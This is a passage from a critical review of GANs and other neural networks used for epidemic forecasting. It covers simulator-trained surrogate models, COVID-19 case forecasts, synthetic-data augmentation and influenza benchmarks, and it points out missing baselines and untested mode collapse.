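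Other researchers plot real and generated series together on a two-dimensional map. In *TriHead-GAN* (2026), a study of carbon-emission data, the new model's samples overlapped densely with the real ones on such a map, while samples from two older GANs partly missed them. Both methods compare whole collections of series, so neither can show whether a generator produces the full range of possible outcomes for each history. A forecaster therefore also has to check coverage on epidemics that the networks have not trained on.

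## GANs trained on simulated epidemics

Researchers who train a GAN on a simulator can simulate as many epidemics as they need, and they know how many people are infected in every place at every moment. A group at Imperial College London did this in a series of studies that began in 2021, using simulations of COVID-19 in an imaginary town. The group wanted a fast substitute for the simulator rather than forecasts of a real epidemic. A spatial model of a city or country can have millions of variables and must advance in small time steps, so modellers often can't run it enough times to compare control measures or refit it to new data.

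Engineers call such a stand-in a reduced-order model. They build one by running the full simulator a limited number of times, compressing its output to a few numbers per time step, and finding a rule for how those numbers change. Older versions used splines or similar interpolation formulas for the rule, but the Imperial group used a GAN.

### The simulated town

*Data Assimilation Predictive GAN (DA-PredGAN) Applied to a Spatio-Temporal Compartmental Model* (Silva, Heaney and colleagues, 2022) simulates a square area 100 km on each side, divided into 100 cells. People can travel only within a cross-shaped part of it, and all homes are in four neighbouring cells, each with 2,000 people at the start. Eight of the 8,000 inhabitants have just caught the virus.

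The simulator is a SEIRS model. It adds to SIR an exposed compartment E, for people who are infected but not yet infectious, and lets recovered people become susceptible again. Without births, deaths and movement, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSI/N + ξR,  dE/dt = βSI/N − σE,  dI/dt = σE − γI,  dR/dt = γI − ξR

Silva and colleagues set the average exposed period 1/σ to 4.5 days, the infectious period 1/γ to 7 days and the duration of immunity 1/ξ to a year. They count people at home separately from "mobile" people, who leave in the morning, spread across the cross by diffusion and return at night. People infect only others in the same group, so each group has its own basic reproduction number R₀, the number of people one infectious person would infect if everyone were susceptible.

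The simulator has four compartments, two groups and 100 cells, so it produces 800 numbers per time step. The researchers ran it 40 times, simulating 45.5 days in steps of 4,000 seconds each time. They changed only the two R₀ values between runs, drawing both at random between 0 and 20, a wider range than the usual estimates for COVID-19.

The 800 numbers move together in a regular way, so a much shorter list can describe them. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which statisticians know as principal component analysis, finds a set of fixed patterns b and describes each moment as the average state ū plus a weighted sum of these patterns:

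u = ū + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₁₅b₁₅

Fifteen patterns captured more than 99.9999% of the variance in the simulations, so the GAN only has to generate the 15 coefficients α, and the formula turns them back into numbers of people in each cell. The simulations compress this well because the simulator follows smooth equations and contains no reporting errors, and real case counts probably wouldn't compress as well.

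### How PredGAN steps forward in time

The forecasting method, PredGAN, uses an unconditional GAN. Its generator receives 100 random numbers and no history, and produces a block of ten consecutive time levels from any stage of any epidemic. The levels are 8,000 seconds apart, so a block covers roughly a day. Each level consists of the 15 coefficients and the two R₀ values. The group treated the resulting table of 10 rows and 17 columns as a small image and generated it with a network designed for images. They expected an unconditional GAN to generalise better than a conditional one, but did not compare the two.

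A random block is no use as a forecast, so the history has to come in after training:

1. Take nine consecutive time levels from the simulator, along with the R₀ values.
2. Choose a random input z and generate a block of ten levels.
3. Compare the first nine generated levels with the nine known ones.
4. Shift z slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and generate again. Repeat until the mismatch stops shrinking.
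5. Take the tenth level of the final block as the forecast.
6. Drop the oldest known level, add the forecast to the others and return to step 2, starting from the latest z.

The mismatch in step 3 is a weighted sum of squared differences over the nine known levels k:

L(z) = Σₖ [Σᵢ wᵢ(α̃ᵢₖ − αᵢₖ)² + ζ Σₕ(R̃ₕₖ − Rₕₖ)²]

Symbols with a tilde are known values, and the others come from the generator. The index i runs over the 15 coefficients and h over the two groups, while w and ζ set how much each part counts. Backpropagation gives the direction for step 4, as it does in training, but here the network's weights stay fixed and only z changes. After nine rounds, the window contains only earlier forecasts.

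This procedure returns one future for each history, which would be a serious fault with real epidemics but is enough here. The simulator is deterministic, so the current state and the two R₀ values determine the future. The test therefore cannot show whether a GAN would miss some of several possible outcomes. Mode collapse could still make the procedure fail if, for example, the generator had stopped producing the late stages of fast epidemics, because the computer would then find no z that matched a history from such a stage.

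Silva and colleagues tested PredGAN on epidemics with R₀ values that they had not used in training. In one, R₀ was 7.7 for people at home and 17.4 for mobile people. Starting on day 21, the forecast for the next time step, a little over two hours later, was off by 0.19 people on average, a relative error of 0.9%. But apart from the daily commute, the number of people in each compartment changes little in that time. For longer forecasts, the group gives no overall error figure, only graphs for three pairs of R₀ values in which PredGAN's curves are almost indistinguishable from the simulator's.

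### Comparison with a bidirectional LSTM

*Digital twins based on bidirectional LSTM and GAN* (Quilodrán-Casas, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared PredGAN with an LSTM that reads each sequence forwards and backwards. The comparison used a single simulation of the same town, with an R₀ of 0.2 for people at home and 10 for mobile people. Both networks used eight time levels, 10,000 seconds apart, to forecast the ninth.

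When the LSTM had to work from its own forecasts, it drifted from the simulation after about 30 steps, or three and a half days. The group therefore added a correction that uses the simulator's output to adjust each new forecast. The table gives the average error of the corrected LSTM and of PredGAN as a fraction of the true values.

| Group and compartment | Corrected LSTM | PredGAN |
|---|---|---|
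| Home, susceptible | 0.179 | **0.078** |
| Home, exposed | **0.170** | 0.210 |
| Home, infectious | **0.164** | 0.182 |
| Home, recovered | 0.888 | **0.264** |
| Mobile, susceptible | 0.409 | **0.175** |
| Mobile, exposed | **0.176** | 0.281 |
| Mobile, infectious | **0.192** | 0.287 |
| Mobile, recovered | **0.353** | 0.503 |

The LSTM had a lower error than PredGAN in five of the eight rows, but PredGAN's average error was lower, at 0.25 against 0.32, because its margins in the other three were larger. For infectious people, who matter most to a health service, the LSTM's error was 10% lower in the home group and 33% lower in the mobile group. In a test that started about halfway through the simulation, the LSTM's error was 30.5 people against PredGAN's 32.9 for the home group, and 1.3 against 2.8 for the mobile group. Quilodrán-Casas and colleagues conclude that the corrected LSTM forecast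 the simulation better, but point out that PredGAN needed data only at the start.

That difference makes the comparison hard to interpret. The LSTM received corrections throughout from the simulation it was supposed to forecast. PredGAN received none, but it trained on every time level of that simulation, so it was reproducing an epidemic from its training data. The LSTM trained on only the first 90% of the time levels.

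Neither network was compared with a simple baseline either. The only other model tested was a plain feed-forward network, whose error reached 9.5 billion people in a town of 8,000 when it started halfway through. An autoregression on the 15 coefficients, or a forecast that repeated the value from the same hour the day before, would have been a more useful comparison, since life in the town largely repeats every day.

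PredGAN was also slower than the simulator because it has to search for a new z at every level. For nine time steps, PredGAN took 1.9 seconds, the simulator 0.45 seconds and the corrected LSTM 0.016 seconds. Quilodrán-Casas and colleagues expect both networks to compare better with simulators that need more computation. That is plausible, since PredGAN searches over 100 numbers however many cells the town has, but a larger model may also need more coefficients and more training runs.

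### Fitting observations with DA-PredGAN

PredGAN needs the full state of the town and both R₀ values to start. A health agency has neither, only counts from some places on some days. DA-PredGAN deals with this through data assimilation, the practice of adjusting a model's state and parameters until its output matches observations. It adds a term for the observed counts to the mismatch:

L_DA(z) = L(z) + ζ_obs Σ (generated count − observed count)²

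The sum covers only the cells and times with observations. The R₀ values are now unknown, so the method starts from a guess and replaces it at each time level with the values in the generated block.

The method first steps forward through the whole period. It then steps backward, matching the last nine levels of each block and taking the first as the new estimate. The backward pass lets a count from day 30 change the estimate for day 5. The passes alternate until the fit stops improving. If a round makes the fit worse, the computer repeats it with smaller changes to z.

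Silva and colleagues created observations by running the simulator with R₀ values of 7.7 and 17.4, recording the counts in five cells and adding 5% noise. DA-PredGAN started from a different epidemic, with R₀ values of 6.5 and 5.7. It matched most of the data within two rounds of forward and backward passes, and both R₀ estimates moved close to the true values. In a harder test, the observations included only counts of infectious people, taken every two days. The final estimates were again close to the true values, and the fitted epidemic resembled the true one even in a cell without observations. The group shows these results in graphs and does not report the size of the remaining errors.

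The fit requires no further runs of the simulator, whereas a conventional search has to rerun the model for every set of parameters it tries, perhaps hundreds of times. The drawback is that someone has to tune the weights for the observations and for the R₀ values by hand, and bad choices either change the solution too early or barely change it at all.

The errors in the artificial observations are also easier to handle than those in real data. The 5% noise raises counts as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over many counts. Missed infections and late reports in surveillance data mostly lower the counts, so their effect remains after averaging. DA-PredGAN has no term for the share of infections that go undetected, so a persistent undercount would lead it to estimate a smaller or slower epidemic.

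### Uncertainty from repeated fits

A single fit gives little information about the forecast's uncertainty. In *A GAN-based Reduced Order Model for Prediction, Data Assimilation and Uncertainty Quantification*, Silva, Heaney and Pain (2021) introduced UQ-PredGAN, which repeats the fit many times from different starting points. They drew 200 pairs of R₀ values from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. For each pair, they added new random errors to the observations and ran DA-PredGAN. They kept the 104 fits that matched the data well enough and used the spread among them as the measure of uncertainty.

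The test epidemic again had R₀ values of 7.7 and 17.4. The observations covered infectious and recovered people in five cells, every two days until day 12. The group reports results for an "effective R₀", the average of the two values weighted by the number of susceptible people in each group. (Epidemiologists usually mean something else by this term, a reproduction number that falls as people become immune.)

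| | Day 12 | Day 16 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effective R₀ | 9.52 | 9.22 | 9.06 |
| Mean of the accepted fits | 8.64 | 8.18 | 8.60 |
| Standard deviation | 2.19 | 2.84 | 3.16 |

The true value is within half a standard deviation of the mean on all three days, and the uncertainty grows after the observations end, as it should in a forecast. The means are weaker as point estimates, since on days 12 and 16 the fitted mean is further from the true value than the mean of the starting draws, which was 10. The fit was also worse for the mobile group than for people at home. Silva and colleagues suggest that this is because the mobile group is about ten times smaller, so it had less influence on the fit, and because its numbers change much faster relative to its size.

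One epidemic isn't enough to measure coverage. The simulator could easily supply a hundred, but the study reports only one.

In theory, repeated fits of this type give the correct distribution only for linear models with normally distributed errors, and an epidemic is not linear. In *Generative Network-Based Reduced-Order Model for Prediction, Data Assimilation and Uncertainty Quantification*, Silva, Heaney and Pain (2023) therefore compared their method with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower standard technique that samples parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data, and report that the results matched closely. This is good evidence that the repeated fits approximate the right distribution for this simulator, but it doesn't show whether the simulator accurately represents an actual town.

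### What the method can't extrapolate to

All the test epidemics came from the simulator that supplied the training data. The 40 training runs use pairs of R₀ values scattered between 0 and 20, so a new pair in that range, such as the test pair of 7.7 and 17.4, typically lies within about two units of a training pair. Silva and colleagues write that PredGAN "never tries to extrapolate, only interpolate previous data". They present this as a strength, because the output of a well-trained GAN will then always look realistic. It is also a danger for forecasters, because a wrong forecast will look as realistic as a right one.

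A new variant usually arrives partway through an epidemic, when many people have already recovered from a slower wave. No training run contains that sequence, because R₀ was constant within each run. The runs do cover a variant that circulates from the first day and differs only in having an R₀ of 12 instead of 6. The GAN might still forecast such an epidemic well when the variant arrives later, since it generates only one day at a time, but none of these studies tested this.

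A variant with a shorter exposed period would cause a subtler error. Suppose its R₀ is 3 and people become infectious after two days on average. In a simple SEIR model with a seven-day infectious period, infections initially double about every four days. Every training run has an exposed period of 4.5 days, so the same growth requires an R₀ of about 4. DA-PredGAN could therefore fit the early counts well with the wrong R₀. It would then forecast that infections start to fall when a quarter of the population is susceptible, but they would actually start to fall at a third. A variant that escapes immunity would be even harder to represent, because in every run people lose their immunity slowly, over a year on average.

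Changes in behaviour raise the same problem. In all 40 runs, people leave home each morning and return each night on the same schedule. If a lockdown kept them at home, the closest blocks the generator could produce would still contain commuters. The fit might match the drop in infections by lowering R₀ for mobile people, which would give a misleading forecast for after the lockdown.

A modeller who recognises such a change can edit one rate in the SEIRS equations and run them again. With the GAN, the modeller has to edit the simulator, produce new runs and retrain. Forty runs are feasible, so this is practical for changes that someone has thought of. Newer work accounts for some of these changes from the start. *MEmilio* (2026), a software package for epidemic simulation, includes networks trained on simulated epidemics across connected regions, with the strictness of public-health measures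 as an input. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models* (2025) reports accurate parameter estimates from another type of generative network, the conditional normalizing flow, on simulations that include an epidemic with two variants.

*ABM-UDE* (2026) keeps more of the mechanism by placing a neural network inside a set of compartment equations. The equations still govern how people move between compartments, and a user can rerun the model with a different contact schedule. The training data come from a simulator that follows individual people, with an intervention on day 49 of 89. The results so far cover only this scenario. The network also learns from the average of many runs, which removes the random variation between runs that a probabilistic forecast has to include.

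## GANs tested on reported case counts

Reported case counts come only from real epidemics, so researchers cannot use a simulator to produce more of them. Most studies that tested GANs on these counts used COVID-19 data and were published between 2022 and 2024. Some used the GAN itself as the forecaster. Others used it to make artificial epidemic curves as extra training data for a different network.

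### Forecasting COVID-19 cases directly

Krivorotko and Zyatkov (2024), in *The Forecasting of the Spread of Infectious Diseases*, used a conditional GAN to forecast newly diagnosed COVID-19 cases in St Petersburg five days ahead. Its input was 20 processed statistics on the epidemic so far. They compared the GAN with a recurrent network and with SEIR-HCD, a mechanistic model that adds hospitalised, critically ill and dead patients to the SEIR compartments. All three models had the same inputs, and their errors were in the same range.

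That is a respectable result for the GAN, but not a reason to prefer it, since a GAN is harder to train and interpret. Other work by the same researchers also makes it difficult to tell what the tie means. Krivorotko and Zyatkov, in *Modeling Epidemics*, found that an ordinary neural network forecast COVID-19 five days ahead about ten times better than SEIR-HCD. That network's inputs included holidays and restrictions, and the researchers retrained it when the Omicron variant appeared. Since one network did far better than SEIR-HCD and two others only matched it, the results must depend heavily on the inputs, the weeks chosen for the test and how well SEIR-HCD fitted the data. A last-value baseline in both tests would have helped to explain the difference.

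In St Petersburg, a combination of the three models had a lower error than any one of them. (Krivorotko and Zyatkov call this bagging, a word that more often means averaging copies of one model trained on resampled data.) Combinations usually help, and a short calculation shows how little this says about the GAN. Suppose the three models have unbiased errors with the same standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

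σ × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

If three models have errors with standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, the error of their average has standard deviation 0.82σ, compared with 0.87σ for an average of two. Adding the third model therefore cuts the error by about 6%, and any other model with errors of the same size and correlation would do the same. Attributing the improvement to the GAN would require comparing the full combination with one that omits the GAN or replaces it with an autoregression.

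Bej, Maulik and Sarkar (2022), in *Time-Series Prediction for the Epidemic Trends of COVID-19*, compared a conditional GAN with linear regressions. They used World Health Organization data to forecast new and cumulative cases and deaths separately for India, Germany, the United States, Italy and Spain, a total of 20 series. The training data ended on 6 April 2021, and the test covered the 116 days from 7 April to 31 July. The generator takes the last three days' counts and one random number, passes them through six layers and returns the next day's count. For longer forecasts, a "rolling update" adds the latest forecasts to the input sequence.

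The comparison of methods uses only counts of new cases in India, rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, and R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the average of the test data.

| Method | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | **0.048** | **0.976** |
| Conditional GAN | 0.075 | 0.943 |
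| Elastic net | 0.316 | −0.009 |
| Lasso | 0.352 | −0.255 |

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, had an error 36% lower than the GAN's. If it used the same three days of input as the GAN, it was in effect an autoregression of order three.

The elastic net and the lasso are also linear regressions, with different penalties, so their poor scores probably come from their settings. The lasso explained none of the variation, as happens when a model forecasts the same number every day. A penalty too strong for data on a scale of 0 to 1 has this effect. Bej and colleagues also tried logistic regression, but that is a classification method, and its error of 204 is evidently on another scale. The GAN therefore did worse than the only linear model that had fitted the data properly.

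The study has no naive baseline, but it lists reported and predicted new cases for 6 to 10 June 2021, so a baseline is easy to add. This table gives the average error over the last four days for a forecast that repeats the previous day's count and for the GAN.

| Country | Previous day's count | Conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|
| India | 5,569 | 242 |
| Germany | 720 | 21 |
| United States | 5,580 | 44 |
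| Italy | 513 | 97 |
| Spain | 6,519 | 159 |

These GAN errors are too small to be believable as forecast errors. Spain reported 3 cases on 6 June, 9,542 on 7 June and 3,504 on 8 June, presumably because of when its health authorities sent in their figures. The GAN's values for those days are 10, 9,456 and 3,605. Three earlier counts can't contain enough information to predict these swings so closely, especially if the model had been running on its own forecasts for two months. It seems more likely that information about the target day reached the model. Bej and colleagues don't describe the rolling update in enough detail to tell whether it did.

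Their summary figures also conflict with each other. They give the RMSE for new cases in India as 557 a day, but India's counts ran from zero to more than 100,000 a day, so an error of 0.075 on the rescaled data means about 7,500 cases a day or more. They also report the explained variance for each series, which differs from R² only in ignoring any constant bias in the forecasts and so can never be lower than R², yet in their tables it is lower for 18 of the 20 series.

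With figures like these, the study is weak evidence for any conclusion, including the ranking of ridge regression above the GAN. It doesn't support Bej and colleagues' claim that conditional GANs can forecast an epidemic three months ahead.

### Making extra epidemic curves

If the shortage of past epidemics is what holds neural networks back, a GAN might be more useful as a source of training data than as a forecaster. *Predicting the Epidemics Trend of COVID-19 Using Epidemiological-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) proposes a system of this kind, T-SIRGAN, which works in three stages:

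1. An SIR model produces simulated epidemics.
2. A GAN takes in the simulations and generates further synthetic data.
3. A Transformer, a neural network that learns which earlier points in a sequence matter for the next one, trains on the synthetic data and forecasts COVID-19 cases.

The paper reports that T-SIRGAN did better than competing methods on real data, but it is unclear how much the GAN contributed. The SIR model can already generate unlimited curves, and the GAN's only information about epidemics comes from the curves it is trained on. The GAN could still help if it were also trained on reported counts and made the smooth SIR curves more like them by adding noise and a weekly reporting cycle. Training the same Transformer three times would test this: on the real data alone, with the SIR curves added, and with the GAN's curves added. Only an improvement from the second version to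 the third would be evidence that the GAN helped.

Mode collapse is also harder to notice in this arrangement, because nobody issues the GAN's output as a forecast. Suppose half of the simulated epidemics peak after six weeks and half after twelve, and the two kinds look alike at first. If nine out of ten curves from the generator have the six-week peak, the Transformer learns to give an early peak a 90% probability. It would do well on synthetic test curves with the same imbalance but badly on the next slow epidemic.

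The T-SIRGAN paper also uses the difference between predicted and reported cases to discuss how well vaccines worked. If the model predicts 1,000 cases and 700 are reported, vaccination may have prevented 300, but people may also have become more careful or taken fewer tests, or the forecast may have been 300 too high.

*Adversarial Training for Predicting the Trend of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) combines a GAN with an LSTM, again for both augmentation and forecasting. It forecasts daily figures for cumulative confirmed cases in Italy, the United States, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the world. The data end before 18 October 2020, so the networks were trained on less than a year of the pandemic.

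Even a poor forecast of cumulative cases can have a small percentage error. If a country has had 1,000,000 cases and records 10,000 more tomorrow, a forecast of no new cases is wrong by about 1% on the cumulative count but by 100% on new cases. The percentage error on cumulative counts is therefore almost useless to a hospital, and because these counts can only rise, a forecast of them will look well fitted on any graph. Ten of the 20 series in the five-country study by Bej and colleagues are cumulative as well.

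The largest augmentation experiment is in *Predicting diarrhoea outbreaks with climate change*, which uses daily sales of loperamide, an anti-diarrhoea drug, as a stand-in for cases in each South African province. The sales data come from a pharmacy company, run from November 2008 to March 2018, and are paired with eight climate variables, including temperature, humidity, precipitation and wind. For each province, GANs generated 20,000 synthetic series of 24 time steps, covering both sales and climate. The researchers then trained an LSTM, a convolutional network (which slides small pattern detectors along the series) and a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method. Adding the synthetic data improved the accuracy of all three by at least 30%. The convolutional network did best when trained on the real data alone, and the LSTM did best with the larger training set.

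This is the most encouraging result in the literature on GANs and disease series, and it fits the view that small training sets limit the accuracy of neural networks. But it is reliable only if the GAN was not trained on the test period and the test data consist only of real sales. If the GAN was trained on the test period, its synthetic series could give the forecasting models information about that period. Synthetic series in the test data could also make forecasting easier, since GAN output tends to be more regular than real data.

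Even if both hold, the result may not carry over to influenza. More than nine years of daily sales give about 3,400 observations per province, while a weekly flu series covering the same period has fewer than 500. The models predict pharmacy purchases, so they may have learned shopping habits along with disease patterns. The gain is relative to the same networks without augmentation, so a seasonal autoregression might have done as well as the augmented networks.

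### Hotspot maps in Macau

In *Predicting the distribution of COVID-19 through CGAN*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a conditional GAN to translate a map of a city into a map of where infected people had been. The input map shows either the city's streets and buildings or the density of one type of place, such as restaurants or schools. They describe the model as a way to predict COVID-19, but it doesn't forecast case counts or dates.

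Zheng and colleagues used data from a single outbreak in Macau, where the health bureau published the movements of 500 patients between mid-June and early July 2022. They turned these movements into a heat map based on 3,982 addresses. They then divided the central part of the Macau Peninsula into 54 square tiles and trained nine models, one for each type of input map. Finally, they applied the models to Taipa, another part of Macau, and compared the generated maps with the real ones.

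| Input map | Similarity to the real map of Taipa |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | 73% |
| Streets and buildings | about 70% |
| Hospitals | 68% |
| Stations | 62% |
| Supermarkets | 60% |
| Homes | 54% |
| Schools | 47% |
| Offices | 41% |
| Hotels | 33% |

The 73% is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues judge the predictions by comparing the images' histograms, which count the pixels at each level of brightness. Histograms don't record where the pixels are. A map with one bright spot over a railway station has the same histogram as a map with the same spot over an empty park, so a model could score 100% and still predict the wrong locations.

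Their other measure, which compares a compressed fingerprint of each image, gives different results. On the peninsula, schools overlapped most with the map of infections, at 0.94, and restaurants tied for lowest at 0.62. In Taipa, the model that used restaurants did best, and the one that used schools was among the worst. The obvious baseline would be a map of where people in Taipa spend their time, since infected people mostly go where everyone else goes.

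A model like this could in principle help a city decide where to put testing sites early in an outbreak. But the Taipa movements come from the same outbreak as the training data, so the test shows at most whether the pattern carries over from one district to another. It doesn't show whether a map would still be accurate two months later.

### Influenza and dengue

No published study seems to have used a GAN to forecast influenza-like illness, flu admissions or dengue and compared its errors with those of other models. No GAN appears to have entered FluSight either. Wang and colleagues trained AEC-GAN on influenza-like illness data, but they judged the synthetic series by how realistic they were. The generative model that Lemaitre and Lessler ran during the 2023–24 flu season is a diffusion model, which has no discriminator.

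In their review *Deep learning architectures for influenza dynamics and treatment optimization*, Adugna, Abebaw and colleagues spend nearly all of the section on GANs describing how they could enlarge small datasets, simulate outbreaks and help design drugs or vaccines. Their section on LSTMs, by contrast, describes forecasts of influenza-like illness from past cases, weather and vaccination rates. *Towards Improved XAI-Based Epidemiological Research into the Next Potential Pandemic*, a 2024 review of AI in epidemiology, found that the COVID-19 literature it covered hardly discusses generative models. It concludes that GANs need further research to produce reliable results.

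The gap is surprising, because influenza would be a much better test than COVID-19. Researchers can train a model on some seasons, test it on others and compare the results with the FluSight baseline and past entries. A team with a working GAN could run it on past seasons with very little work. Some teams may have done so and not published disappointing results.

### Baselines, waves and scores

The table below sets out how the six studies tested their GANs. A dash means that the abstract does not mention the item.

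| Study | Compared with | Naive or ARIMA baseline | Epidemics covered | Probabilistic score | Check for mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krivorotko and Zyatkov | SEIR-HCD, recurrent network | – | COVID-19 in one city | – | – |
| Bej and colleagues | Four regressions, for India only | No, though ridge regression is similar | 19 months of COVID-19 in five countries, one test window | No | No |
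| T-SIRGAN | Competing methods | – | COVID-19 | – | – |
| *Adversarial Training* | "Standard models" | – | COVID-19 to October 2020, five countries and the world | – | – |
| *Predicting diarrhoea outbreaks* | The same forecasters without synthetic data | – | Over nine years of drug sales | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nothing but other input maps | No | A few weeks of one outbreak | No | No |

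The most important limitation is the missing baselines. An obvious baseline for a five-day forecast of daily cases is the count on the same weekday a week earlier, which already includes the weekly reporting cycle. A GAN that is as accurate as SEIR-HCD could be much more or much less accurate than that baseline.

COVID-19 waves differed in variant, season, immunity and public response, so one test window is closer to a single observation than to 116. A model that happens to suit a declining wave will perform well on every day of it. Results from five countries are not five independent tests either, because the same variants reached all of them within months. Bej and colleagues trained on more than one wave, but they tested on a single period and did not report how accuracy differed between rising and falling cases.

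The absence of probabilistic scores is odd, because the main attraction of a GAN is that it produces a distribution. Bej and colleagues present their method as probabilistic regression and argue that it captures noise whose size varies over time. But they score it with RMSE, mean percentage error and R², which are all calculated from a single forecast for each day. A plain network trained on squared error could have produced those forecasts more easily.

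### Mode collapse has not been measured

Neither Bej and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested for mode collapse, and the abstracts of the other four studies do not mention it. Adugna and colleagues mention it, but as a general risk in training GANs that careful tuning should prevent. Nobody seems to have observed it in GANs trained on surveillance data, so the claim that it has spoiled epidemic forecasts is an inference from how GANs train and from experiments on images. The inference is reasonable because surveillance data has all the conditions that encourage collapse, such as a single observed future for each history.

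The closest thing to an observation of collapse comes from Macau, where the generator returned entirely grey tiles, with no hotspots, for some types of input. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to input maps with too few points. Collapse could also explain it, since a generator that gives the same blank output for many different inputs has lost most of the variety in its training data. Their explanation is simpler, though, and an almost empty map gives a GAN little information to use.

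RMSE could not have revealed the problem reliably. Take again the dip that leads to either 200 or 800 admissions with equal probability. What the score shows depends on how the researcher gets a single number out of the generator:

| Generator | Mean squared error of one draw | Mean squared error of the average of many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, half at 200 and half at 800 | 180,000 | 90,000 |
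| Collapsed, always 800 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Always 500 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

With one draw per day, the correct generator and the one stuck at 800 get the same score. Averaging many draws exposes the generator stuck at 800 but does not distinguish the correct one from the one stuck at 500. Bej and colleagues do not say which procedure they used. If they used a single draw, that could also explain part of why their GAN did worse than ridge regression, because a perfectly calibrated generator scored this way has an RMSE 41% higher than that of the best point forecast.

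A researcher could properly check the trained generator from the five-country study without new data by holding each three-day history fixed, drawing 1,000 values for the next day and recording the range of the middle 90%. Over 116 days and five countries, about 522 of the 580 reported counts should fall inside these ranges. If the draws for each history were almost identical and only 100 counts fell inside, the noise would be having almost no effect on the generator's output.

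Low coverage alone would not prove mode collapse, because a new variant can push counts outside any forecaster's intervals. Repeating the test on the training period would help to distinguish these causes. If the generator's intervals have a sensible width and cover the training outcomes but miss the later ones, the later epidemic probably differs from those in the training data. Intervals with almost no width even in the training period are a fault of the generator.

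## Neural networks against statistical models on past influenza seasons

Researchers have tested other neural networks on past influenza seasons much more often than GANs, usually against at least one statistical model. Most of these studies report that the network forecast more accurately. The margin depends heavily on which statistical model it was compared with and what data each model was given.

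### Search and weather data in Hong Kong

Influenza in Hong Kong does not follow a regular winter cycle. The city had no flu season in 2013, one in 2014 and two in 2015. In *Forecasting influenza in Hong Kong with Google search queries*, Xu, Gel and colleagues (2017) forecast visits for influenza-like illness per 1,000 consultations at about 50 outpatient clinics, one and two weeks ahead. They knew of no earlier use of deep learning for infectious-disease surveillance.

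Their plain feedforward network has two hidden layers of 50 and 100 units. It has 79 inputs: nine weather measurements for each day of the week, the popularity of 13 Google search terms in English and Chinese, and three earlier ILI values. They refitted every model each week on the previous 104 weeks, so the network had to fit about 9,200 weights to 104 weeks of data.

Two of the models it was compared with used the same inputs. The generalised linear model predicts the logarithm of the ILI rate as a weighted sum of these inputs. The lasso does the same but drops inputs that contribute little. ARIMA used only past ILI values. The table gives the RMSE from January 2014 to January 2016.

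| Model | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| Generalised linear model | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Lasso | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Neural network | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Weighted average of all four | **1.53** | **1.68** |

The network's error was 19% lower than ARIMA's one week ahead and 30% lower two weeks ahead. Some of that gap must reflect the search and weather data, because the network's advantage over the lasso, which also used those data, was only 6% and 8%. The lasso could probably have done better too, because the penalty that Xu and colleagues chose removed past ILI values from its forecasts every week.

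The network also timed the three peaks best in one-week-ahead forecasts, missing by an average of a third of a week, compared with two weeks for ARIMA. But it underestimated illness in all three seasons, and three peaks are too few to establish which model times them best.

The weighted average looks more accurate than it would have been in real use. Its weights depend on each model's accuracy in recent weeks, which Xu and colleagues measured over windows of 8 to 26 weeks. They kept the windows that gave the most accurate forecasts in the test seasons, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which windows those would be.

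### Neighbouring regions and similar seasons

Later studies tried to extract more information from the ILI record itself. In *A Study on Graph-Structured Recurrent Neural Networks and Sparsification*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) connected several LSTMs according to a map of the ten US health regions, because a rise in one region may come before a rise in a neighbouring one. Some of the LSTMs take a region's recent values and its neighbours' as input. Another combines their output with the region's own values to forecast the next week. Regions with similar levels of flu activity share weights, which gives each LSTM more training examples.

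Li and colleagues tested this graph network on 135 weeks from January 2013 to August 2015. Averaged over the ten regions, its RMSE was 0.345, compared with 0.404 for an autoregression on the last three weeks and 0.395 for an ordinary LSTM. The LSTM was only 2% better than the autoregression on average, and it was worse in four regions. Most of the improvement came from adding the neighbours' values and sharing weights. Li and colleagues did not test an autoregression that included the neighbours' values, which might have achieved much of the same improvement.

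Li and colleagues also tested ARGO, an autoregression that uses the past 52 weeks and 100 Google search terms. Its average error was 0.371, and it beat the graph network in two regions. They suspect that national search patterns did not represent some regions well. They chose two groups of regions "after some experiments" and mention no separate validation data, so they may have tuned the network on the test period.

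EpiDeep pools seasons rather than places. Adhikari, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *EpiDeep*, noticed that a season can resemble different past seasons as it unfolds. In the southeastern United States, 2012/13 began like 2011/12, then looked more like 2003/04 and ended like 2009/10. EpiDeep uses these similarities in three steps:

1. It compresses the season so far, and the same weeks of every past season, into short lists of numbers called embeddings. Training places similar seasons close together.
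2. It makes a second set of embeddings from the complete past seasons.
3. It learns to translate the first kind into the second, which gives an estimate of where the current season will belong once it is complete.

The forecast combines this estimate with the output of an LSTM run on the season's data so far. Adhikari and colleagues tested it on national data from seven seasons, 2010/11 to 2016/17. The table shows their results for forecasts of the next few weeks, averaged over the seven seasons.

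| Model | RMSE | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| EpiDeep | **0.54** | 15.0% |
| ARIMA | 0.63 | **14.4%** |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.91 | 31.6% |
| LSTM | 0.91 | 31.9% |
| Average of the most similar past seasons | 0.92 | 34.0% |
| Average of all past seasons | 0.94 | 27.3% |

The paper's main claim is that EpiDeep beat "non-trivial baselines by up to 40%". That figure comes from the comparison with empirical Bayes, a statistical method that fits a shifted past season to the weeks observed so far. EpiDeep's RMSE was 14% lower than ARIMA's, but its percentage error was slightly higher. RMSE gives most weight to large misses, which tend to occur near the peak, so EpiDeep was probably better in busy weeks and ARIMA in quiet ones. The ordinary LSTM did far worse than ARIMA on both measures, which Adhikari and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data.

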